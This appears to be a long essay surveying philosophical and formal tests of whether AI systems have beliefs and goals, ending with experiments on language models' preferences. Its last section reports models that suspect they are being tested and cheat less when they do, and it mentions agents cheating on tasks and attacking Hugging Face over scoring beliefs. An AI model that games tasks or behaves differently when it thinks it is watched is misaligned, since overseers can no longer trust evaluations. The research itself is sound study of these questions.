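*Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (Fodor, 1980) treats beliefs and desires as relations to mental representations. If Fodor's industrial-strength realism is true of a language model, engineers should be able to find a distinct structure in the model for each belief. The same structure should appear when the model wants or doubts the same thing, and its parts should recombine, so that "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" use the same parts in a different arrangement. If engineers changed the structure for "the bridge is closed" to "the bridge is open", the model should plan a different route and give drivers different advice, while its unrelated beliefs stayed the same. Results like these across many subjects would strongly favour Fodor's view.

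Dennett's alternative would gain support if the intentional stance kept predicting a model's behaviour well in new contexts and researchers searched thoroughly but found no such structures. It would gain more if several models had the same apparent beliefs but their activations were organised in unrelated ways. But a failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the researchers may have used the wrong labels, as Nanda and colleagues' work on Othello showed.

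Most of the findings so far fit both Fodor's view and Dennett's. Othello-GPT seems to represent the squares of the board as separate inner states that researchers can read and change, as Fodor would expect. But a map also has separate parts that can be changed, and it is not made of sentences. A truth direction shows how a model may distinguish true statements from false ones, but not that it stores each belief as a separate item. Dennett could accept all this, since in 1981 he expected some loose version of the inner pattern to turn up.

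Research on intentions is just as hard to interpret. When writing a rhyming couplet, some language models represent a possible final word well before they reach it, which looks like a plan. The philosopher Iwan Williams points out that a rival rhyme continues to influence the line. If the model has chosen "hat", for instance, the line may also suit "cat". Williams concludes that if such states are intentions, they are not intentions in the same sense as ours, which involve a firmer commitment. Friedman and Duede reply that people also make plans that leave a second option open.

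Neither Fodor nor Dennett would have reason to call a truth direction a belief if it had no effect on anything a model would do, because both expected beliefs to help explain behaviour. They disagree about a system that would act in all circumstances as if it believed something, but has no distinct internal structure corresponding to that belief. Fodor would deny that it had the belief and Dennett would not. Block's table is an example, but nobody can build it, and nobody has shown that any language model is another example.

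## Can the test be run as a calculation?

Dennett never gave a formula for how well the intentional stance predicts a system, but the bit-counting he applied to dots also works for behaviour. Suppose an animal is in the middle of a corridor. Before each trial, an experimenter tosses a coin to decide which end gets food, and hangs a lamp above the food. The animal then goes left or right. Listing 1,000 of these moves takes 1,000 bits.

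Anyone who knows where the food was can describe the moves more briefly with the rule "it heads for the food" and a list of exceptions. If the animal goes the wrong way in 5 percent of trials, an efficient list of the exceptions takes 1,000·H(0.05), or about 286 bits. Stating the rule takes perhaps a few dozen more, so the whole description is about a third as long as the list of moves.

The rule "It heads for the brighter end" predicts the moves just as well as the food rule, because the lamp always hangs above the food. A million more trials of the same kind would not separate the two rules. The experimenter can separate them by tossing a second coin to decide where the lamp goes. If the animal is after food, encoding 1,000 moves with the food rule still takes about 286 bits. The brightness rule is now right only about half the time, so using it doesn't shorten the encoding.

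A third rule, "it turns towards the stronger smell", mentions no beliefs or desires and still ties with the food rule. To distinguish the two, the experimenter could let the animal watch her seal the food in an airtight box. But in a corridor with only two ends, a mechanical rule can be a table with two entries, one for each position of the food, and will always be hard to beat. In a maze with hundreds of junctions, that table would be very long, while "it heads for the food" would hardly grow. The claim that the intentional stance predicts best is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the conditions and the other descriptions being compared.

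### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two kinds of description. A device description states which output follows which input. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best available step towards it. The probability that a system is an agent, given its behaviour, is then

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

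Here M_g is the probability of the observed moves, averaged over every agent description on a list, and M_d is the same average for the device descriptions. The formula assumes that "agent" and "device" are the only possibilities and were equally likely beforehand. The calculation is closely related to the compression test, because an efficient code uses −log₂ P bits to record a series of moves that has probability P. Each bit by which the agent account is shorter than the device account doubles the odds that the system is an agent.

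Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their list of goals contained only the four balloons, and they allowed for any rate of mistakes. A device description gave a move for each combination of what was directly in front of the triangle and what it had done last. There are 24 combinations and four possible moves, which makes more than 10^14 tables. Here are three of their results, converted into bits:

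| What the triangle does | Moves | Bits to list the moves | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 25 | 50 | 26 | 54 |
| Reaches the blue balloon by a detour | 66 | 132 | 121 | 104 |
| Moves at random | 100 | 200 | 204 | 208 |

The triangle that made the detour took 66 moves when 36 would have been enough, yet the odds are almost 100,000 to 1 that it is an agent. This is because something that reacts only to the square in front of it would have difficulty reaching that balloon at all. The formula gives a 92 percent probability that the random triangle is a device, although describing it as either a device or an agent takes longer than listing its moves. By Dennett's test, there is therefore no pattern in its moves, but the formula still divides all the probability between those two descriptions.

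Another triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device account of this path takes 93 bits. An agent account takes 133 bits if the goal must stay the same and 44 if it can change, so the verdict depends on whether the list of agents includes any whose goals can change. The test classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device, but this showed only that wanting a balloon was a poor explanation of its path. Avoiding walls was not one of the four goals, though Orseau and colleagues noted that one might be tempted to say the triangle wanted to do so.

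On this approach, what happens inside a system doesn't matter. The policy network in AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, can choose good moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

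*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) reports what looks like the opposite rule, that a system is not an agent if a short formula describes its behaviour. The two rules can be reconciled by distinguishing mechanical formulas from those that mention a goal. A short mechanical formula, such as the one for running in circles, counts against agency, while a short formula that mentions a goal counts in favour of it when every mechanical formula for the same behaviour is long.

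Orseau and colleagues also considered a general version, in which every possible program is a device description and a program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^−ℓ. The difficulty is that a program that works out how to reach goals is itself a device. Adding a goal to it gives a device description that is longer than the agent description only by the length of the planning program. The agent description's advantage can therefore never exceed that number of bits, however long we watch.

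One way around this is to penalise programs that take a long time to run. But the penalty doesn't count the time that agent descriptions spend on planning, so almost everything may then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggested compensating by, for example, doubling the penalty for the length of a goal, but it is hard to see why doubling would be the right correction.

### How much does a goal predict?

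MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how strongly a system's behaviour points to a given goal, instead of whether the system is an agent. They score each outcome with a utility function, U, and assume that a system pursuing U picks action a with a probability proportional to

e^(β·U(a))

The number β measures competence. At zero the system chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. For a single choice between n actions, the score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

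MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of log P_β(action) − log(1/n)

In the paper's example, a mouse goes towards a piece of cheese 80 percent of the time. The best-fitting β is log 2, and the score is 0.19, compared with 0.69 for a mouse that always goes towards the cheese. These scores use natural logarithms. In bits they are 0.28 and 1, which is the saving per move from using the goal to predict the mouse instead of listing its moves. The animal in the corridor scores 0.71 bits per move, or 714 bits over 1,000 moves, which is 1,000 minus the 286 bits for its exceptions. MEG is therefore the same as the compression test, except that it does not count the bits needed to state the goal.

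MacDermott and colleagues proved that the score stays the same if we rescale the utilities and is zero for anything the system cannot affect. The score also stays the same if we reverse the utilities, because β can be negative. A mouse that always runs away from cheese therefore scores just as high for wanting cheese as one that always runs towards it. The measure thus has the same ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the measure could give a negative score to any system that does worse than chance. That would amount to assuming that systems are not anti-rational, which Dennett's interpreter also assumes.

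The measure can also give a higher score to a goal other than the one the designer had in mind. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a windy grid without being blown off a cliff. MacDermott and colleagues widened the target area in steps and gave the agent the best possible policy each time. Its score for the official goal fell as the area grew, because more policies would have done well by accident. But when they allowed any goal in the calculation, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares and the goal of reaching only those squares explained its path better.

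Means and ends are also hard to tell apart. If a system affects next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must score at least as high for caring about tomorrow as for caring about next week. This makes long-term goals easier to detect, but the scores don't show which goal the system has for its own sake.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They imagine a maze with no cheese, where wandering is as good a way of getting cheese as any other, and a maze where a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They think random behaviour in such mazes is indistinguishable from pursuing a goal. But where every move leads to an equally good outcome, the formula predicts random moves at every β, so every mouse scores zero. MacDermott and colleagues say we should read the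 score as a measure of evidence, so a zero here means that the maze provides no evidence about what the mouse wants.

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about how finely we should describe goals is stronger. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Further trials can separate many of these goals, for example by swapping the cheddar for mozzarella, but there are always more candidate goals than trials. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. They may be right. The fit is relative to the model, as a passenger's speed is relative to the train, but an observer can still get it wrong.

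### Beliefs that follow Bayes' rule

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) assume that we already know how the system works inside, and ask whether we can consistently interpret its internal states as the beliefs of a rational agent. Their proposal does not involve prediction. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent must act to earn rewards without seeing the full state of the world.

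Their interpretation assigns to each internal state m a belief ψ(m), which gives a probability to each possible hidden state of the world. Suppose the system takes action α(m), receives input i and moves to the internal state m′. The interpretation is consistent only if

ψ(m′) = ψ(m), updated by Bayes' rule on the action α(m) and the input i

The system must also always take the best action, given these beliefs and the rewards in the problem. Biehl and Virgo use the word "agent" for the system and the problem together.

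For example, a simple robot in the corridor might have a smell sensor that points to the correct end four times out of five, and a counter that starts at zero. The counter goes up by one for each smell from the left and down by one for each smell from the right. After five sniffs, the robot goes left if the counter is positive and right if it is negative. We can read a count of n as a belief that the odds are 4^n to 1 that the food is on the left. Each new smell from the left should multiply the odds by four, and adding one to the counter does this. If the counter could not go above 3, this reading would fail, because a fourth smell from the left would leave the supposed belief unchanged.

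But we can also read the count as odds of 9^n to 1. The robot then believes that its sensor is right nine times out of ten, which is false but consistent, and it goes to the same end as before. Biehl and Virgo intend to allow false beliefs like this because they want to know whether a system reasons consistently, which depends only on the system and not on its surroundings.

This definition is strict in that it requires exact Bayesian updating, so a person who only approximates this will not qualify as solving any realistic problem. It is also lax, because every machine perfectly solves a problem in which the world has only one possible state and every action earns the same reward. Biehl and Virgo offer their definition as one example of what a precise account could look like, and expect other assumptions to lead to other notions of an agent.

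### Does every system have a goal?

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, return to outward behaviour, but assume that the observer knows everything a system would do in response to any series of inputs. They call this its policy, π. To interpret the system, the observer imagines a world, ε, which sends it inputs, reacts to its actions and sometimes registers a success that the system can't see. The imagined world represents both what the system believes and what it wants. If S(π, ε) is the probability of at least one success, the interpretation is permissible when

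S(π, ε) ≥ S(π′, ε) for every other policy π′

Every system has at least one permissible interpretation. For example, we can imagine a world in which success is impossible. Every policy then scores zero, so whatever the system does is the best it can do.

A stricter condition would exclude this trick. An imagined world specifies a policy if no other policy does as well in it, so that someone who knew the system's beliefs and goal could work out exactly what it would do. But this condition is not limited to real agents. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a companion paper by the same researchers, proves that some imagined world specifies a policy exactly when the policy is deterministic, meaning that it involves no chance.

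One half of the proof shows that a policy involving chance can't be uniquely best. Suppose an animal goes left 60 percent of the time and right 40 percent. If going left succeeds with probability a and going right with probability b, the animal succeeds with probability 0.6a + 0.4b. This is never more than the larger of a and b, so always going left or always going right does at least as well.

The other half starts with any deterministic policy and a world where success depends on following it. As long as the system follows the policy, it has a 3 in 4 chance of success at each step. After one wrong move, it has no further chance of success. A system that always follows the policy will eventually succeed with probability 1. One that always departs from it at the third move has a 1 in 64 chance, or (1/4)³, of never succeeding.

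So a broken thermostat that always does the same thing passes the stricter test, because we can say that it believes it must do exactly this or fail, but the animal in the corridor does not pass if its 5 percent of errors are truly random. These theorems show that, without further conditions, there is no special class of agents whose behaviour only beliefs and goals could make sense of. McGregor and colleagues therefore question whether one can distinguish agents from non-agents in principle, as Orseau and colleagues tried to do.

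The theorems are less of a problem for Dennett, who required more than consistency. The world that checks every move contains a complete copy of the policy, so describing that world takes at least as many bits as describing what the system does. An interpretation like this fails the compression test because it never gives a shorter description of the system's behavior. McGregor and colleagues also doubt that such interpretations would be useful, and they say their framework has a crucial gap because it cannot rank one permissible interpretation above another.

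Program length alone can't fully separate agents from devices. If we allow all goals and all programs, we can turn any device description into an agent description by adding a fixed-length instruction to check each move against the device's. We can also turn any agent description into a device description by adding a fixed-length planning program. So the shortest descriptions of the two kinds differ in length by at most a constant. To separate agents from devices more sharply, we have to count calculation time as well, or limit which goals and mechanisms we consider.

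Limits on the system also make a difference. In an old puzzle, a driver must go straight on at one junction and turn at the next to get home, but he can't tell the junctions apart or remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns, or always goes straight on, he never gets home. If he goes straight on with probability p, he gets home with probability p(1 − p), so the single best policy for a driver with no memory is to toss a fair coin at each junction. McGregor and colleagues use a version of this puzzle to show that their second theorem can fail when the candidates have limited abilities, and they suspect that such limits may help to identify the better interpretations.

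Their framework also produces an odd result about how beliefs change. Suppose an agent's first move has a 90 percent chance of success and leads to room X if it succeeds and room Y if it fails. The rooms look the same. Action A would bring a second success in room X, and action B would bring a first success in room Y. An agent that wants to succeed at least once should choose B, since in room X it already has what it wants. We can say that it knows it is probably in X and does not care about a second success, or that it wants success from now on and is certain it is in Y. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour, so the belief we ascribe depends on how we describe the goal.

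### What does the modeller have to choose?

All four proposals end in a calculation or a proof, but somebody has to supply the ingredients.

| Proposal | Which goals are candidates | How descriptions compete | What counts as the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | A list, or every program | By prior odds and by how well they predict | Fixed inputs and outputs |
| Biehl and Virgo | Rewards in any decision problem | They do not compete | A machine with known internal states |
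| MacDermott and colleagues | Utilities over chosen variables | Each is compared with random choice | The variables labelled as decisions |
| McGregor and colleagues | Success in any imagined world | They do not compete | Fixed inputs and outputs |

The prior odds matter little when there is enough behaviour to observe. In the grid, one triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, which multiplied the odds that it was an agent by about 940. An observer who started at even odds would be almost certain that it was an agent, but one who had thought agents a thousand times rarer than devices would still be undecided. After the detour to the blue balloon, even the second observer would give odds of nearly 100 to 1 that the triangle was an agent.

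The result depends on which candidate goals are listed, and more data of the same kind will not correct a bad list. If the list leaves out light, a moth will look like a poor seeker of food. A list that includes every possible goal makes a high score too easy to get. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic system gets the highest possible score if its goals can be defined over its own actions. A language model would then count as perfectly goal-directed towards whatever text it writes, so the score would be uninformative. They avoid this by measuring goals over other variables, such as positions in a maze, and mention penalising complicated goals as an alternative. The penalty is closer to Dennett's test and leaves less to the modeller's judgement.

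The modeller also chooses an assumption about how likely each mistake is. Orseau and colleagues treat all wrong moves as equally likely, while MacDermott and colleagues expect worse mistakes to be rarer. The choice makes no difference in the corridor, where there are two options and equal stakes, but it matters when some mistakes are much worse than others.

The choice of where to draw the system's boundary is mostly harmless, as in the example of a person holding a stick in Abel and colleagues' paper. But all the proposals start from a given boundary, so an observer can't use them to decide where to draw it.

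The conditions in which a system is observed may matter most. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start leads them into different parts of the environment. They suggest that a system's true goals may be the ones that still predict its behaviour when conditions change, but they leave this idea to later work.

### Changing the conditions on purpose

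Some of that work tests for goals by changing the system's environment. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes that a system intended an outcome if it changes its behaviour once that outcome is guaranteed whatever it does. If the experimenter feeds the animal wherever it goes, and it stops heading for the end with the food, then by this test it had been going there to eat. By the paper's own account, the test may ascribe intentions to a very broad range of systems, since it applies to anything that adapts to such changes.

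Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, applies a similar test to the thermostat. If it is connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will respond to a cold room by making the room colder. It pursues its set temperature only as long as everything around it stays the same. To keep succeeding after changes like this, a system would need a model of what causes what.

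Richens and Everitt proved a theorem to this effect, which Levine explains with a medical example. Suppose that treatment A works only for patients with a certain gene and treatment B only for those without it. A program has to choose a treatment without knowing who has the gene, but it does know the proportion of patients who have it, α, which an experimenter can vary. If A cures its patients with probability a, and B cures its patients with probability b, the program should switch from one to the other when

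α·a = (1 − α)·b

If the program switches at α = 0.25, it is acting as if a were three times b. By repeating this with many different changes, an observer can work out the program's whole causal model of whatever affects its success. The closer the program's choices are to the best possible, the more accurate the result. The theorem doesn't show whether or how the program represents this model.

The observer has to know in advance that the program wants to cure people, because behaviour alone cannot reveal both its goal and its beliefs. Levine thinks "goal" and "belief" still need precise definitions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, start by assuming that a model of the world guides the agent, and derive limits on how well anyone could predict its behaviour in new surroundings from its behaviour in old ones. In the corridor, for example,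 an observer who has watched a thousand trials with the lamp above the food still cannot predict where the animal will go when the two are apart.

An observer who can design any environment she likes may, in principle, be able to identify an agent's goal by experiment. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), she must also be able to observe everything relevant, and the agent must pursue its goal perfectly and carry it over perfectly to new environments. The paper considers these assumptions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues for starting from the mechanisms that produce behaviour, because behaviour alone can easily mislead us about what is happening inside. Information about what is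 happening inside can also help us interpret behavioural tests. For example, an animal that walks away from food may not want it, or may have a false belief about where it is, and reading the belief separately would help us decide between these explanations.

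## What do tests on current AI systems show?

Suppose a language model is asked to choose between saving ten lives in one country and ten in another, and it chooses the first. To show that it has a preference in Dennett's sense, a researcher would have to fit a set of preferences to some of its choices and use them to predict what it does in other situations. She would then have to check that they predict better than a description that mentions no preferences, such as "it picks whichever option comes first", or that they predict as well with less effort. Few experiments on language models do all of this. Most show either that a goal or ranking fits a model's behaviour, or that it stops fitting when conditions change.

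### Goals set in the prompt

Goals that researchers assign are the easiest to study, because the researchers know what they asked for. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on tasks with simulated blocks. In one task, the model had three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure a block as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10 percent each time.

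A model may build a poor tower because it is bad at measuring or because it doesn't take enough trouble. To separate these explanations, Everitt and colleagues also tested how accurately each model could measure a single block when it had nothing else to do. From this they simulated the tower it could build if it took as much care in the larger task. The score for goal-directedness is

(actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

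Two blocks chosen at random make a tower 15 centimetres high on average. A model that could reach 17 centimetres but only reaches 16.5 scores 0.75, because it gains 1.5 of the 2 centimetres it could have gained over that average.

Most models scored below 1 on this task, and the two best were so close to 1 that the difference could be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and continued without taking them. Adding encouragement to the prompt narrowed the gap but did not close it.

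The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, so a model's score on one task helps predict its score on another. This pattern is projectible but modest, because every task involved blocks and newer models have replaced the ones tested. The study does not compare the assigned goal with another explanation of the same moves. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to keep its answers short could also make it take too few measurements.

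*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests some rival explanations. In its experiments, the model GPT-OSS-20B had to steer through a grid to a marked square. A model with a habit of going right and down, for example, would do worse if someone rotated the grid. GPT-OSS-20B did about equally well when the researchers rotated or reflected the grid, or swapped the start and the goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

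The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves went towards it. The model may want keys a little, it may believe a key could be useful, or the mention of a key in its instructions may draw it to the key without any want or belief. These runs don't show which explanation is right. But even with the useless key there, 97 percent of the model's moves were among the best available, so the assigned goal still predicted most of what it did.

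### Choices that fit a ranking

It is harder to find out whether a model has preferences that nobody assigned to it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, presented 23 models with pairs from a list of 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot, and made them answer "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and repeated the questions. They then gave each event x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), chosen so that this formula fitted the answers as well as possible:

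P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

The function Φ turns the difference in utility into a probability, which is one half when the averages are equal and approaches 1 as the difference grows.

No ranking can fit a model that chooses x over y, y over z and z over x. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all triples of options would form a cycle like this, since two of the eight possible sets of answers do. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent did. The larger models' utilities also better predicted choices that Mazeika and colleagues had not used to calculate them. For the two models checked, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the rankings changed little when the questions were in other languages, had typing errors, or came after a long passage of code.

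Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. This is a small test of projectibility, because it uses answers to one kind of question to predict answers to another.

These results rule out random choice, but a good fit does not show that the AI system wants anything. Chess federations use a similar formula to rate players from their results, and it predicts games well even though the game of chess has no preference about who wins. Any process that orders things consistently will produce a ranking. In a language model, that process might be as simple as scoring each event by how favourably people write about it. Mazeika and colleagues did not fit an alternative model of this kind to the same choices.

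Their questions also required no work from the models. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start work on whatever they chose. In one experiment, models chose between doing a number of items and doing twice as many. Some of the work was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and some was creative, such as inventing metaphors. When the answers were equally long, models usually chose the smaller job more often for tedious work than for creative work, and the difference tended to be larger in more capable models. Aversion to tedium therefore predicts these choices better than aversion to length, which would lead models to choose the smaller job equally often for both kinds of work.

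All 20 models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The average effect was strong enough that, with other features equal, a model would pick the alternative about six times in seven. Wang and colleagues had reconstructed some of the questions from what models wrote when they were free to write anything. These were the favourites of nearly every model, which the researchers call a preference for leisure. A simpler explanation is that models choose these questions because the answers are the text they are most likely to produce anyway. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

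Some models often chose an option because of its position, regardless of its content. Wang and colleagues found fewer cycles in the choices of more capable models, but when they excluded models with a strong position bias, this trend weakened for questions and was no longer statistically significant for professional tasks. Mazeika and colleagues had interpreted a habit of answering "A" as how models express indifference when forced to choose, because treating such answers as ties improved the utilities' predictions. They may be right, but we can also describe the habit without mentioning indifference, by saying that the model answers "A" when nothing else determines its choice.

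### When the question changes

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked the same model to compare lives in eleven countries. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "no preference" for every pair when they added a neutral answer.

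GPT-4o may rank lives by nationality and hide this when it can, as a tactful person might. Or the ranking may exist only when the question forces one. We can tell these apart by testing whether such a ranking affects anything else the model does.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a test of this kind on seven other models. They calculated each model's utilities for religious groups, animal species, countries and policies. These utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4 percent of new choices. They then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on technical failures. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, such as saving lives in a particular country, if its work was the best. A model that wanted the outcomes it ranked highly should work harder for them.

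The models did not do better work when a sponsor promised an outcome they ranked higher. A panel of AI judges, who did not know which outcome was at stake, preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome in 51.2 percent of the comparisons they could decide, which is no better than chance. The judges could recognize better work, because when Zhou and Ackerman simply urged the models to do well, that version won 76.8 percent of the time. The sponsor's promise could also affect the quality of the work, which suggests that the models did not simply disbelieve it. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, the work won only 40.5 percent of the time against work with no sponsor.

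The utilities are a real pattern in the answers, and they can be used to predict answers to more questions of the same form. But a desire should predict more than answers. If someone consistently says she would rather save whales than pandas, we also expect her to try harder to save whales.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from direct questions and used them to predict choices in games. The models' answers suggested more concern for others and for the environment than they showed when they played. Even so, the estimates usually predicted choices at least as well as assuming that the models pursued the intended preferences almost perfectly. Both approaches attribute preferences to the models, so comparing them does not show that an intentional description is needed. The paper also reports that its method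 cannot uniquely separate a model's preferences from its mistakes, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

Models can also give inconsistent estimates of what someone else wants. If a model estimates that a customer would pay £30 for a lamp and £20 for a vase, it should also estimate that she would pay £10 to swap the vase for the lamp. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested judgments of this kind and found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them.

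### People are inconsistent too

If preferences that change with the wording of a question are not real, people may not have many real preferences either. The speaker in Jessica's satirical blog post *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* makes this point about beliefs. When her audience objects to the word, she replies that people's reported beliefs also depend on how one asks and often fail to explain their decisions.

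Khan and colleagues found that reversing the order of the answer options in an opinion survey, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. This compares the effect of format on models with differences of opinion between people, but format affects people's answers too, as Khan and colleagues note. It would be fairer to give people and models the same questions in the same two formats. Wang and colleagues also had no human results to compare with theirs.

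*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports a more direct comparison, using cues known to affect shoppers. Like people, every model was more likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure than when it suggested practical use, and on average the models chose it more than twice as often. The sizes of the effects did not always match those in people. Paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account raised the models' choices of the premium product by only 36 percent, although similar changes have a substantial effect on people.

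An inconsistency like this doesn't do much harm to an intentional description. "It spends more freely on treats" is a short addition that predicts many choices, like "he makes mistakes in subtraction" for the boy at the lemonade stand. Erratic inconsistency does more harm. When Khan and colleagues asked models to answer as people from a particular country would, the models' answers were on average about six times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. Even when they optimised the prompt for the purpose, the models' answers were still about twice as far.

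### Wrong goals and random mistakes

When a model does something its designers did not intend, it may be pursuing a different goal or just making random mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of each there is. They generally gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance is how much its attempts differ from that average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

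Suppose two models repeatedly write a program that has to pass ten checks, and each fails 40 percent of the checks on average. The first model always fails the same four, so its error of 0.4 is all bias and its error-incoherence is zero. The second passes each check in a random 60 percent of its attempts. Its squared bias is 0.4², or 0.16, and its variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, so its error-incoherence is 0.24/0.4, or 60 percent. The first model might have a different goal, such as skipping the difficult cases to finish sooner, but attributing a different goal to the second model would not help us predict its failures.

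Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors became, even among attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less random than those of smaller models on easy questions, but as random or more so on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI systems' failures at complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

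Their results don't show that the models have no goals. Error-incoherence is a share of a model's errors, not of its behaviour. If a model passes a check with probability p, then

error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

Measured by error-incoherence, a rare failure always looks almost entirely random. A model that passes 95 percent of the time has an error-incoherence of 95 percent, although "it is trying to pass" predicts nearly everything it does. An agent that cheated in one run out of a hundred, always for the same reason, would have an error-incoherence of 99 percent. The measure also compares whole runs, so if an agent pursued one goal steadily throughout a run and a different one in the next, it would not reveal either goal.

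Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion is limited because they chose tasks with clear right answers, where they thought training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They worry that systematic errors will come to dominate where training rewards the wrong thing. Incoherence may not be unique to AI. In a survey they report, one group ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. The more intelligent the first group thought something was, the less coherent the second group tended to find it.

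### Models that suspect a test

These experiments are all tests, and some models now recognise tests. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than its other recent models, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic also used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for suspicion the model had not voiced. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 percent of the transcripts from one set of audits, these tools linked a choice the model made to awareness of a test, compared with between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for saying almost nothing about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

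One small experiment suggests how large the effect could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos with additional safeguards. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs. When peralice added a line at the start of the prompt saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from a single task.

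If a model behaves well in a thousand tests, "it doesn't cheat" is a short and accurate description of the record, but "it doesn't cheat when it thinks someone is testing it" is just as accurate. More tests like these can't show which is right, because the two descriptions make different predictions only when the model thinks the situation is real. Further trials with the lamp above the food would have the same limitation. The record is highly compressible, but the pattern in it may not be projectible to ordinary use.

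The best explanation for this failure may itself be a belief. The claim that Fable 5.2 cheats less when it believes someone is testing it predicts what it did both with and without the extra line. We predict people's behavior the same way, since they also act differently when they think someone is watching. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face partly because of what they believed about how a test would be scored.

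A rival, mechanical description is "it cheats less when the prompt contains the word *benchmark*". peralice's experiment cannot rule this out, because it tested only one added line. Bennett's unity condition suggests a test that could. Researchers could give the model various clues that have nothing in common except that each is evidence of a test, such as an implausible company name, a stray file of scoring code or a customer who never replies. If all of them reduced cheating, the mechanical description would have to list each new trigger, while the description that mentions a belief about being tested would stay the same length.

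Researchers would still have to find out which belief was responsible. The added line told Fable 5.2 that the benchmark measured behaviour, so the model may have concluded that cheating was unwelcome rather than that someone was watching. To separate these beliefs, researchers could tell the model that a real customer objects to shortcuts, without hinting at a test.

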